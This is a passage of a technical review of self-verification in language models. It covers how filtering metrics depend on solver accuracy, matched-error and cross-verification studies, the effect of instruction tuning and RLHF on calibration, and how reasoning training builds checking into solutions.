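accuracy after filtering = a × t / (f + a(t − f))

absolute gap = a(1 − a)(t − f) / (f + a(t − f))

The relative gap removes the factor 1 − a, as intended, but keeps the factor a. For fixed t and f, with t > f > 0, the relative gap rises from zero towards 1 − f/t as the solver improves. When 90% of the answers are wrong, even a modest false positive rate lets through enough wrong answers to outnumber the right ones.

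The table shows a verifier that always accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones.

| Solver accuracy | Accuracy after filtering | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Share of verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 points | 4.8% | 45% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 20.0% | 65% |
| 75% | 81.8% | 6.8 points | 27.3% | 77.5% |

The relative gap rises almost sixfold even though the judge stays the same. The absolute gap peaks when the solver is right about 45% of the time.

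Counting correct verdicts doesn't help either, as the last column shows. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case: if a model is right on 90% of questions, a rater who accepts every answer without reading it will also be right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. It is 65% in every row of the table.

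### How much of the published trend is arithmetic

In *Mind the Gap*, the relative gap more than doubles between Qwen-1.5 4B and 72B, from 6.92% to 14.96%, while the absolute gap rises only from 2.14 to 2.47 points. Solver accuracy rises from 50% to 75% over the same range, so some of the increase in the relative gap must come from dividing by a smaller error rate.

We can estimate how much with the constant-rate calculation used earlier for Llama-3 8B. The relative gap depends on t and f only through their ratio, so we can calculate t/f from a model's relative gap and accuracy. By this estimate, Qwen-1.5 4B is about 15% more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, and the 72B model about 24%. Both models grade generously. The most common grade was 10 out of 10 for every model whose grades the paper plots. For each pair, the table shows the relative gap the larger model would have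 had with the smaller model's t/f.

| Models compared | Solver accuracy | Relative gap, smaller model | Larger model, if t/f had stayed the same | Larger model, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5, 4B and 72B | 50% and 75% | 6.92% | 9.9% | 14.96% |
| Qwen-1.5, 4B and 32B | 50% and 70% | 6.92% | 9.4% | 8.40% |
| Qwen-2, 1.5B and 72B | 49% and 82% | 9.96% | 15.6% | 14.34% |
| Llama-2, 13B and 70B | 22% and 48% | 1.79% | 3.9% | 12.22% |
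| Llama-3, 8B and 70B | 46% and 74% | 6.16% | 9.6% | 13.24% |

From Qwen-1.5 4B to 72B, arithmetic accounts for about 3 points of the 8-point rise. From 4B to 32B, it accounts for slightly more than the whole rise. The same is true of Qwen-2, where compute grows 48-fold from the 1.5B to the 72B model but the ratio shows no sign of improving. In both Llama families, the larger model scores well above the prediction, so some aspect of its judging improved.

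These are rough estimates, since they apply a formula for single questions to averages over a whole benchmark. This matters little when t is only slightly larger than f, because the relative gap is then almost proportional to solver accuracy, and the distribution of easy and hard questions has little effect. The estimates also assume that a judge of constant skill would have a constant f, which is a more serious problem. If larger models make subtler mistakes, a judge that didn't improve would accept more of them, and its ratio would fall. The flat ratio in Qwen-2 could then mean that the models became better judges at about the same rate as their errors became harder to catch.

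### Are a stronger model's errors harder to catch?

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this with 15 instruction-tuned models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 4,444 questions 64 times. About half the questions were mathematics, and the rest were general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Every model then judged a sample of answers from all 15 models, including its own, by writing an explanation and then a verdict.

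Strong solvers make most of their mistakes on hard questions, so comparing all the errors directly would have been unfair. To measure error detection, the researchers kept only the questions that every solver had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong answer per solver for each question. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

With the questions matched in this way, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the mathematical errors made by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those made by Qwen3-32B. Its acceptance of right answers depended much less on which model wrote them. If half the answers were right and the verifier accepted 95% of those, filtering would raise accuracy from 50% to 75% at the 32% false positive rate, but only to 53% at the 83% rate.

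The pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly all the verifiers. It also held on mathematics when Zhou and colleagues added a model with 235 billion parameters and when they tried two other verification prompts.

One of their examples shows what may be going on. Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both pick 2 (1 chance in 36) or both pick an odd prime (25 in 36), and the probability is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added the case where the sum is odd and concluded that the probability was 100%. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the answer and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2 and got 25/36, but its argument was otherwise orderly. Qwen2.5-72B accepted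 that argument as sound, although it had solved the problem when checking Llama's answer.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether such cases were typical by having another model search about 99,000 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. These surface errors became rarer as solvers became stronger. A verifier that mostly catches surface errors would therefore look worse as its solver improved. This fits what Cobbe and colleagues suspected about their trained verifiers in 2021.

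Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial models as fixed raters of answers and explanations from seven other models, and found a similar result. The most accurate of the seven tended to write the answers that were hardest to judge, and the raters had difficulty mainly with wrong answers. But the stronger models' errors probably fell on harder questions, which could explain part of this, so the matched comparison is better evidence.

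A similar pattern appears in self-correction, though the evidence is weaker. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7% of its own errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for a Claude model. Subtler errors would explain the DeepSeek model's lower rate, but the three models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. Correcting an error is also a different skill from noticing one. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and the Claude model only 10.1%, yet they corrected similar shares.

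### Changing the solver and the verifier separately

When the judge and the answers change together, we can separate their effects by changing one at a time. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained five models both to summarise texts and to point out flaws in summaries, and had people rate whether the criticisms were helpful. They then varied the two separately by pairing critics with summarisers of different strengths.

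Stronger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. The second effect was larger, so stronger models were better at criticising their own summaries. On simpler artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, the trend was less consistent, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the five models had different pretraining data. The researchers ranked the models by how well they fitted the fine-tuning data rather than by compute.

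*Mind the Gap* contains a similar experiment on the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 base models. The absolute gap rose with the verifier's pretraining compute when the solver was held fixed, and fell as the solver's compute rose when the verifier was held fixed. The paper reports both results for chain-of-thought scores and for multiple choice with a separate cutoff for each question.

The relative gap grows with the verifier's compute even when the solver is fixed, which is the best evidence against the objection that the gap only reflects solver accuracy. With a fixed solver, every verifier judges answers with the same share of right answers and the same kinds of mistakes, so by the formula above, the gap can grow only if t/f grows. Since neither solver accuracy nor the difficulty of the errors can explain the trend, the larger verifiers in these families were better at telling right answers from wrong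 ones.

The reported gap also shrinks as the solver's compute grows. For Llama-2, this suggests that the stronger solvers' errors were harder to separate from their right answers. The three Llama-2 models solve 12%, 22% and 48% of GSM8K, so the gain from filtering their answers would rise from about 5 to 8 to 10 points if the verifier had the constant rates in the earlier example. The shrinking gap is weaker evidence for Qwen-2, because its larger models solve well over half the questions, and in that range the absolute gap would shrink even if the verifier's rates stayed constant.

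Most of the pairings, however, involve a model judging another model's answers, and a model could be particularly bad at spotting its own errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models judge each step of solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5, and it was worst at finding errors in its own work. This may reflect favouritism, but GPT-5 was also worst at finding errors in Gemini's work, so Gemini's errors may simply have been hard to find. A study that tested only self-verification couldn't have distinguished these two explanations.

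The cross-verification experiment holds the answers fixed and shows that the larger models judge them better. It can't show which part of their training made them better, because the verifiers differ in more than compute, such as data quality in Qwen-2 and parameter count in Llama-2.

### Where a stronger verifier adds little

Zhou and colleagues also looked at when a verifier's own ability matters. Averaged over all questions, models that solved more problems had higher balanced accuracy as verifiers, in a nearly straight line. Splitting the mathematics questions by difficulty, defined as the average success rate across all the models, gave different shapes:

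- On medium questions, which the models solved 40 to 50% of the time, verification improved steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard questions, solved 10 to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% after some initial gains.
- On easy questions, solved 80 to 90% of the time, verification improved steadily until the verifier itself could solve about 90% of them. Beyond that, small differences in solving went with large differences in verification.

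Hard questions are difficult to verify partly because verifiers often work out their own answer and compare. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of which match, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. The small model Qwen2.5-3B got this right, but GPT-4o, as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard questions, 39% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct answers contained a solving mistake of this kind.

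Question difficulty therefore mainly affected how often verifiers accepted right answers. It had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones, which depended much more on the solver's strength. The derivation simplifies by assuming constant rates, since t varies with the question and f varies with the solver.

The researchers compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as filters on the same answers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy questions, on very hard ones, and when the solver was strong. In those conditions both verifiers helped little, adding around 10 percentage points at most. Filtering helped weaker solvers more. On fairly easy mathematics questions, Google's Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered their answers and by 2.5 points afterwards.

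Scaling up a self-verifying model strengthens the solver along with the verifier, and extra verifier strength helps least when the solver is strong. The apparent steepness of the trend will also depend on the benchmark. The same series of models could show steady gains on medium questions and a plateau on hard ones. The study's results can't be used to quantify this in terms of compute, because its models are all post-trained, come from several developers and are ranked by solving ability.

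### Whether to control for solver accuracy

Solver accuracy strongly affects the score, so adjusting for it seems natural. In the earlier fit to 16 models, with a separate intercept for each family, the relative gap rises 6.0 points per tenfold increase in compute. Adding solver accuracy to the same equation changes that slope to about −2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −7 to +4.

Compute may still improve self-verification. Within these families, solver accuracy and log compute have a correlation of 0.95, so it is hard to separate their effects with only 16 models, and the interval is wide enough to include a useful positive effect. The adjustment also removes too much, because it takes out both the arithmetic effect and the effect of problem-solving ability, which is a mediator and so part of what compute contributes.

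Giving every verifier the same answers is a better control. It holds constant the share of correct answers and the kinds of errors, while preserving any advantage a verifier gets from being a better solver. However, it doesn't measure self-verification as a developer would use it, with each model checking its own answers. Ideally, a study would report results for both setups, with true and false positive rates listed separately for each pairing of solver and verifier.

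Fully separating judging from solving would require comparing verifiers that solve equally well, and results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that such verifiers can still differ in how well they judge. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly all of the easiest mathematics questions, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differs by about 10 points. On hard questions, Qwen3-32B solves about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they verify almost equally well.

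The absolute gap is the relevant measure for a developer who only wants to know how much filtering will add to a larger model's output. On GSM8K, the chain-of-thought filter raises Qwen-1.5 4B's accuracy from 50.2% to 52.4% and Qwen-1.5 72B's from 74.6% to 77.0%. Filtering adds about the same number of points to both, although the larger model is far more accurate.

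## How instruction tuning and RLHF change a model's confidence

How well a filter with a fixed cutoff works depends both on whether the verifier scores right answers above wrong ones and on where those scores lie relative to the cutoff. If a verifier gives a right answer a 75% chance of being correct and a wrong one 60%, a cutoff of 70% separates them. If the verifier becomes more confident and gives them 90% and 75%, the same cutoff keeps both. Post-training can shift a model's confidence this way, which matters for the many self-verification studies that used post-trained models, including Zhou and colleagues' work on matched errors.

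Instruction tuning trains a model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on good responses to requests. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

### Why next-token prediction rewards calibrated probabilities

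In pretraining, a model's loss at each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that on a large set of two-option questions a model gives 70% to its preferred answer, which is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. If it gave the preferred answer 60% instead, the loss would be about 0.673, the lowest possible. Reducing the loss therefore pushes the model's confidence towards the true frequency, which makes it calibrated.

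This covers answers that consist of one token. An open question, such as the capital of France, has many acceptable wordings ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and pretraining never scores a model on the meaning they share. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why calibration should often extend to meanings anyway. They ask a model the same question 50 times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and take the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Their argument has three steps:

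1. A model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of a certain simple kind would reduce its loss. One such adjustment is to make every wording of the preferred answer less likely whenever the model is 70% confident. The researchers proved this step.
2. Pretraining doesn't leave easily learned improvements of this kind unused. This is an assumption, though it has some theoretical support.
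3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can tell, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up giving each answer. The researchers proved a weaker version, which is that a small circuit could then compute the adjustment.

The argument predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It doesn't extend to models after training for reward, because that training doesn't use this loss. It also doesn't cover chain-of-thought answers to hard problems, because a model can't predict its answer before working it out.

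Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of mathematical and factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Many instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated, and these were usually overconfident. Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, for example, their most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of the 50 attempts produced it.

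The researchers also tested the explanation by training a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's final answers would be distributed. The models that could learn to do this were also better calibrated.

These experiments measure confidence from repeated attempts at a question, without having a verifier judge the answers. The argument applies to one-word verdicts only if pretraining included enough text in which someone judges a worked solution. It applies even less well to verdicts that follow written reasoning, the kind that produced the clearest trend in *Mind the Gap*. Even a base model's verdicts may therefore be badly calibrated.

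### Why training for reward sharpens them

Suppose a calibrated model assigns 60% probability to its preferred answer on a two-option question, and is then trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it samples answers with its original probabilities, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The average is highest, at 0.60, when the model always gives its preferred answer, which means assigning 100% probability to an answer that is right 60% of the time.

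In practice, RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). For a calibrated model that gives one of two answers probability p, that answer earns p on average and the other earns 1 − p, so:

new log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) + (2p − 1) / β

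The log-odds of a probability are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The added term has the same sign as the log-odds, so it moves every confidence further from 50%. With β = 1/3, confidences of 30%, 60% and 80% become about 11%, 73% and 96%.

Multiplying all the log-odds by 2.5 has almost the same effect, giving 0.11, 0.73 and 0.97. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, divides the log-odds, so in this simplified case a temperature of 2.5 would almost exactly undo the training. Real reward models also score tone, length and much else, so the distortion could be less regular.

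### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a calibrated verifier judges 400 answers, 100 at each of four confidence levels, and tuning then multiplies its log-odds by 2.5.

| Confidence before tuning | Confidence after tuning | Right answers out of 100 | Passes a cutoff of 0.8 before tuning | Passes a cutoff of 0.8 after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 30 | No | No |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 60 | No | No |
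| 0.7 | 0.89 | 70 | No | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 80 | Yes | Yes |

Calibration gets much worse. Expected calibration error, the average distance between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers, rises from zero to 0.17. Discrimination doesn't change, because the answers stay in the same order of confidence. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is 0.71 before and after. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

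The cutoff of 0.8 now keeps any answer that originally scored about 0.64 or above. It keeps 200 answers instead of 100, and 75% of them are right instead of 80%. Since 60% of all the answers are right, the gain from filtering falls from 20 points to 15, although the verifier is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A quantile filter set to the top quarter still keeps the same answers and gains 20 points.

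Sharpening can also make a fixed cutoff work better. With a cutoff of 0.9, the untuned verifier would reject every answer, while the tuned one would keep the 100 best and gain 20 points.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful verifier either. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model whose confidence is always 70% and whose answers are right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose between its answers. Some papers also use "calibration" to mean the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses AUROC as a measure of calibration.

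*Mind the Gap* measures its main trend with a fixed cutoff, a written grade of at least 8 out of 10, so the trend depends on both properties. The choice of filter matters even before post-training, as it did for Llama-3 8B's multiple-choice verdicts. Song and colleagues could use the same cutoffs for all their base models because most of them did best at similar ones. Models that have had different amounts of reward training may do best at different cutoffs.

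### What happened to calibration in real models

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found almost exactly the pattern in the simplified example. They mainly studied models without post-training, but they also ran what they called a quick experiment on versions trained with RLHF, which looked very badly calibrated. A temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different evaluations. They showed the results as curves and gave no error figures. They also warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that a change of temperature couldn't correct.

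OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) also documented the effect of RLHF on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. Developers seem to have stopped publishing such results. The two researchers checked the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

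Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had models trained with human feedback state their confidence in words. The stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, which suggests that RLHF can distort the probabilities without destroying the information behind them. However, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found that a Llama model trained to state its confidence gave different confidence figures in responses that contained the same answer.

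In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute more of the miscalibration to instruction tuning. They tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on either Alpaca, a dataset generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers. They then measured calibration on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and a multiple-choice exam. Tuning generally made calibration worse, and Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model did no significant further harm.

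This doesn't contradict the Anthropic result. Kadavath and colleagues compared RLHF models with models that had no post-training, while Zhu and colleagues compared theirs with a model that instruction tuning had already damaged. The RLHF run by Zhu and colleagues was also light, because it used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A longer or less restricted run might have had a larger effect.

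Their result for instruction tuning is harder to reconcile with Nakkiran and colleagues, who expect instruction tuning to preserve calibration because it uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. Nakkiran's group compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, an instruction-tuned version, and a version further trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, and the first two were better calibrated.

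Overfitting could explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues trained their models on a small dataset three times over, and calibration generally got worse with each pass. On the multiple-choice exam, some of the models were better calibrated after the first pass than the original model was. LoRA, which limits how much training can change a model, greatly reduced the harm to calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument applies to models with a low loss on new text similar to the training data, and a model that has overfitted a narrow set of instructions no longer has a low loss on such text.

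Post-training can also affect self-verification. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) report evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. If this raises the scores of right and wrong answers alike, a quantile filter will keep the same answers, but a fixed cutoff will let more wrong ones through.

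### Causes and repairs

The simplified derivation assumed a reward for being right, but *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models tend to favour confident answers regardless of their quality. This is another source of overconfidence, because a model trained against such a reward learns to sound sure whether or not it is right. Benchmarks may add to the problem. Most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a developer who trains for high scores encourages guessing.

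Yu and colleagues changed the reward. Their method has a model answer each training question several times and rewards correct answers. Correct answers also get a bonus for agreeing with the other attempts, and wrong answers get a bonus for disagreeing with them. After training, agreement among the attempts should be a better sign that the answer is correct. They trained three models on one question-answering dataset and tested them on that dataset and three others. The table gives the averages, with confidence measured by how much the sampled answers agree in meaning.

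| Model | Calibration error at the start | With a reward for correctness only | With the agreement bonus | AUROC at the start | With a reward for correctness only | With the agreement bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

Rewarding correctness alone had little effect, perhaps because earlier post-training had already sharpened the starting models. The agreement bonus improved both measures in all three.

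The AUROC results matter more for the question of compute. Changing the temperature can't reorder the answers, so it would have left AUROC unchanged, but this training raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 without additional pretraining. Post-training can therefore change discrimination as well as calibration, and a quantile filter doesn't fully remove its effect from a comparison of post-trained models. These results concern agreement between answers, though, and post-training might affect a separate judging step differently.

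### The scaling trend after instruction tuning

Song and colleagues repeated part of their study on post-trained models, testing Qwen-1.5-Chat and Llama-2-Chat on GSM8K and Qwen-2.5-Instruct on MATH. The relative gap showed no scaling trend in either Qwen family. It rose with compute for Llama-2-Chat, but that family has only three models.

The missing trends are weak evidence against an effect of compute. In the Qwen-1.5-Chat family, even solver accuracy didn't rise steadily with model size, so something in post-training evidently disturbed the usual relationship between size and mathematical ability. The relative gap depends on solver accuracy even when the judging stays the same. Song and colleagues also point out that some recent models, such as Llama 3.1, already went through a form of self-improvement in post-training. Such a model may gain little more from filtering its own answers,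 even if it judges them well.

Post-training could hide a real effect of compute in a simpler way. Suppose a developer gives its largest model the most reward training. That model may rank its answers better than a smaller one does, but if the training also pushes many mediocre answers over the cutoff, both models could end up with the same gap. In the worked example, sharpening alone reduced the filter's gain by a quarter.

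Instruction tuning could also make pretraining compute appear to improve self-checking when it doesn't. If the larger models in a family learn from tuning to follow a verification prompt and the smaller ones don't, the gain from filtering answers with the model's own checks will grow with compute, even if all the models recognise errors equally well. The sudoku results in *Mind the Gap* are compatible with this. Instruction tuning raised the gain from filtering from 17 to 23 points for Qwen-2 72B, while the gain for Qwen-2 7B stayed close to zero. The number of puzzles each model solved hardly changed. But the 72B base model already gained far more than the 7B, so tuning only widened an existing difference. Tuning may have improved the larger model's reasoning about the puzzles as well as its grasp of the instructions.

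There is no general rule for which bias will be larger. With a fixed cutoff, the same sharpening can lower or raise the gap, depending on where the cutoff is. Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by choosing each model's cutoff on a separate set of questions, or by reporting AUROC alongside the gap. Neither step would show whether a model scored poorly because it misjudged the answers or because it misunderstood the prompt.

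### Whether base models avoid the problem

Song and colleagues compared only base models, which have had no RLHF, so differences in reward training can't explain the trend. Some base models, such as Qwen's, have seen instruction data during pretraining, but a base model generally isn't trained to do what a prompt asks.

A wrong answer can be a plausible continuation of a text. A textbook, for example, may present a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that this undermines many tests of reasoning in base models. If a researcher marks a response wrong based on its first letter, the model may have failed to reason, or it may have produced a plausible continuation that was not the correct answer. They call this the instruction-following confound.

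They illustrated the point with 13 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read 7,600 prompts of a valid form. In one, the premises were that if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner, and that Ann had lunch. The model had to continue after "Therefore". In the matching invalid prompts, the second premise was instead that Sam made dinner, which doesn't establish whether Ann had lunch. Most of the models usually completed both forms by repeating whichever half of the first premise hadn't yet been repeated, which gives a valid conclusion in the first form and a fallacy in the second.

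A base model asked to verify a solution could behave similarly and write "Correct" because such text usually continues that way. Chan and colleagues make their argument about reasoning tests on base models of any size, but the problem could explain the trend in self-verification only if it were worse in small models than in large ones. Song and colleagues attribute the failure of their smallest models partly to a lack of instruction following, and their results make it possible to examine this explanation.

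The next table estimates how much more likely each filter was to keep a right answer than a wrong one, using the same constant-rate calculation as for Qwen-1.5 earlier. The quantile filter needs only a good ranking, while the grade filter needs the model to write a short assessment and then a suitable number.

| Base model | Quantile filter, multiple choice (top 0.8) | Written grade of at least 8 |
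|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22% | 3% |
| Llama-2 13B | 20% | 8% |
| Llama-2 70B | 22% | 29% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 32% | 21% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 18% | 20% |

Written grades from the smallest model in each family barely separate right answers from wrong ones, but the same models' multiple-choice probabilities separate them about as well as those of the largest models. Llama-2 7B evidently has some ability to recognise its errors that doesn't show up in its written grades. A good part of the rise in the grade column may therefore come from larger models using a grading scale better.

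The comparison between columns is rough. The models grade generously, so the grade filter probably keeps most answers, including most wrong ones, and can't favour right answers by much. That problem would come from where the grades lie relative to the cutoff, and the model might still rank its answers well. Larger verifiers did better with both formats when the answers were held fixed, so judging can improve even though the quantile filter's figures are flat. Qwen-1.5 0.5B gained nothing from either filter, so some small models may simply be poor judges.

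Adding examples to the prompt helps separate the two kinds of failure. Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own proposed answers were true or false. Without examples, the models typically gave poorly calibrated probabilities close to 50%. Examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so the models could already rank their answers to some extent, but their probabilities didn't show how likely each answer was to be right. Song and colleagues included four examples in their prompts, which should have reduced the problem but probably didn't remove it. Chan and colleagues caution that a model may copy the format of the examples without doing the task.

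Chan and colleagues recommend testing instruction-tuned models because their wrong answers are more likely to reflect failures of reasoning. But this would reintroduce the differences in post-training that Song and colleagues wanted to avoid. A researcher could address both concerns by giving every base model in a family the same brief instruction tuning, with the same data and no reward training, then comparing how well the models rank a shared set of answers. The tuning might still teach larger models more than smaller ones, so the comparison would also need a simple check that each model follows the prompt, such as whether it rejects a solution that ends with an absurd number.

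## Reasoning training and checking during the solution

OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and many later models write out long reasoning before they answer. Such a model may calculate that Mrs. Lim made $700, write "wait", notice the 24 unsold gallons and change its answer to $616 before anyone asks it to check its work. A study of self-verification then records only the $616, so the correction counts towards the model's solving ability and a separate verification pass has fewer errors to find.

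### Why a reward for right answers can favour checking

Developers usually teach this kind of reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, the reward r for each attempt is then compared with the others:

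advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model attempts the milk problem eight times. Four attempts include a recheck, and three of those end with $616. Only one of the other four does. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the attempts with a recheck and −2 for the others. The model will therefore recheck more often, even though rechecking itself earned no reward. Training may reinforce both a recheck that found a mistake and a "wait" that just tends to appear in correct attempts, because the reward is the same for both.

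The size of the rewards also affects how long a model keeps working. If a right answer scores R and a wrong one scores −W, answering has a positive expected value only when the chance of being right exceeds W / (R + W). With R = 1, that threshold is 50% for W = 1 and 75% for W = 3. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* that models wrote longer solutions when right answers earned less relative to wrong ones, and interpreted this as a kind of trained risk aversion. But with a plain reward for right answers, the solutions of both models they trained grew until many exceeded the allowed length, and accuracy fell.

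If the checks do work, they change what a later verification pass can achieve. Suppose a model's first answers are right 60% of the time on questions of equal difficulty, and its check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the model starts again whenever the check rejects an answer, its final answers will be right 82% of the time. If a researcher then asks it to verify those final answers, and it repeats the same check with the same verdicts, it will accept them all. The second pass adds nothing, and the measured false positive rate is 100% instead of 30%, although the model is as good a judge as before. If the second check has the same error rates but its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it raises accuracy to 93%, a gain of 11 points compared with 22 from the first check.

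### Compute that pretraining FLOPs leave out

The estimate C ≈ 6ND excludes both the reinforcement learning and the longer solutions that result from it. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations to write one token, so a solution of 4,000 tokens takes about 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs, four times as many as a solution of 1,000 tokens. Two models with the same pretraining compute can therefore differ greatly in how much compute they use for each answer and each verdict.

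If a developer gives its largest models the most reasoning training, this can bias the trend in self-checking with pretraining compute in either direction. The trend will look too steep if the training improves the models' judgment, and too flat if it leaves fewer errors for a verification pass to catch.

### Verifying one's own answers and other models' answers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a New York University study, provides the broadest comparison of models before and after such training. It covers 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of these, 21 are post-trained: seven Qwen2.5 models, six Qwen3 models, four Llama 3 models, and four smaller DeepSeek-R1 models trained on the outputs of the full-size R1. The other 16 are base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

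The nine benchmarks include GSM8K, problems from the AIME mathematics competition, commonsense questions, graduate-level science questions and two parts of the MMLU exam. The researchers generated the other three, which consist of sudoku grids, matrix multiplications and logic puzzles. Each verifier read a question and an answer, reasoned about the answer and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt always described the answer as a student's, so nothing in the prompt indicated when an answer was the model's own.

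The study's main measure is verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right (precision) minus the solver's accuracy. This is almost the same as the absolute gap in *Mind the Gap*, except that it is calculated over a whole benchmark at once instead of question by question. As a result, verifier gain can be high even when the verdicts wouldn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. Suppose a solver is right 90% of the time on an easy question and 10% of the time on a hard one, and a verifier accepts 90% of answers to the easy question and 10% of answers to the hard one, whether they are right or wrong. Then 82% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 50% of all answers, so the verifier gain is 32 points.

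The researchers tested the measure by having 12 solvers answer each question up to ten times, stopping when a verifier accepted an answer. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement across the 144 pairings of solver and verifier, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three. The measure therefore seems to rank pairings reasonably well, even if verifiers sometimes score higher on it just for recognising that a question is easy.

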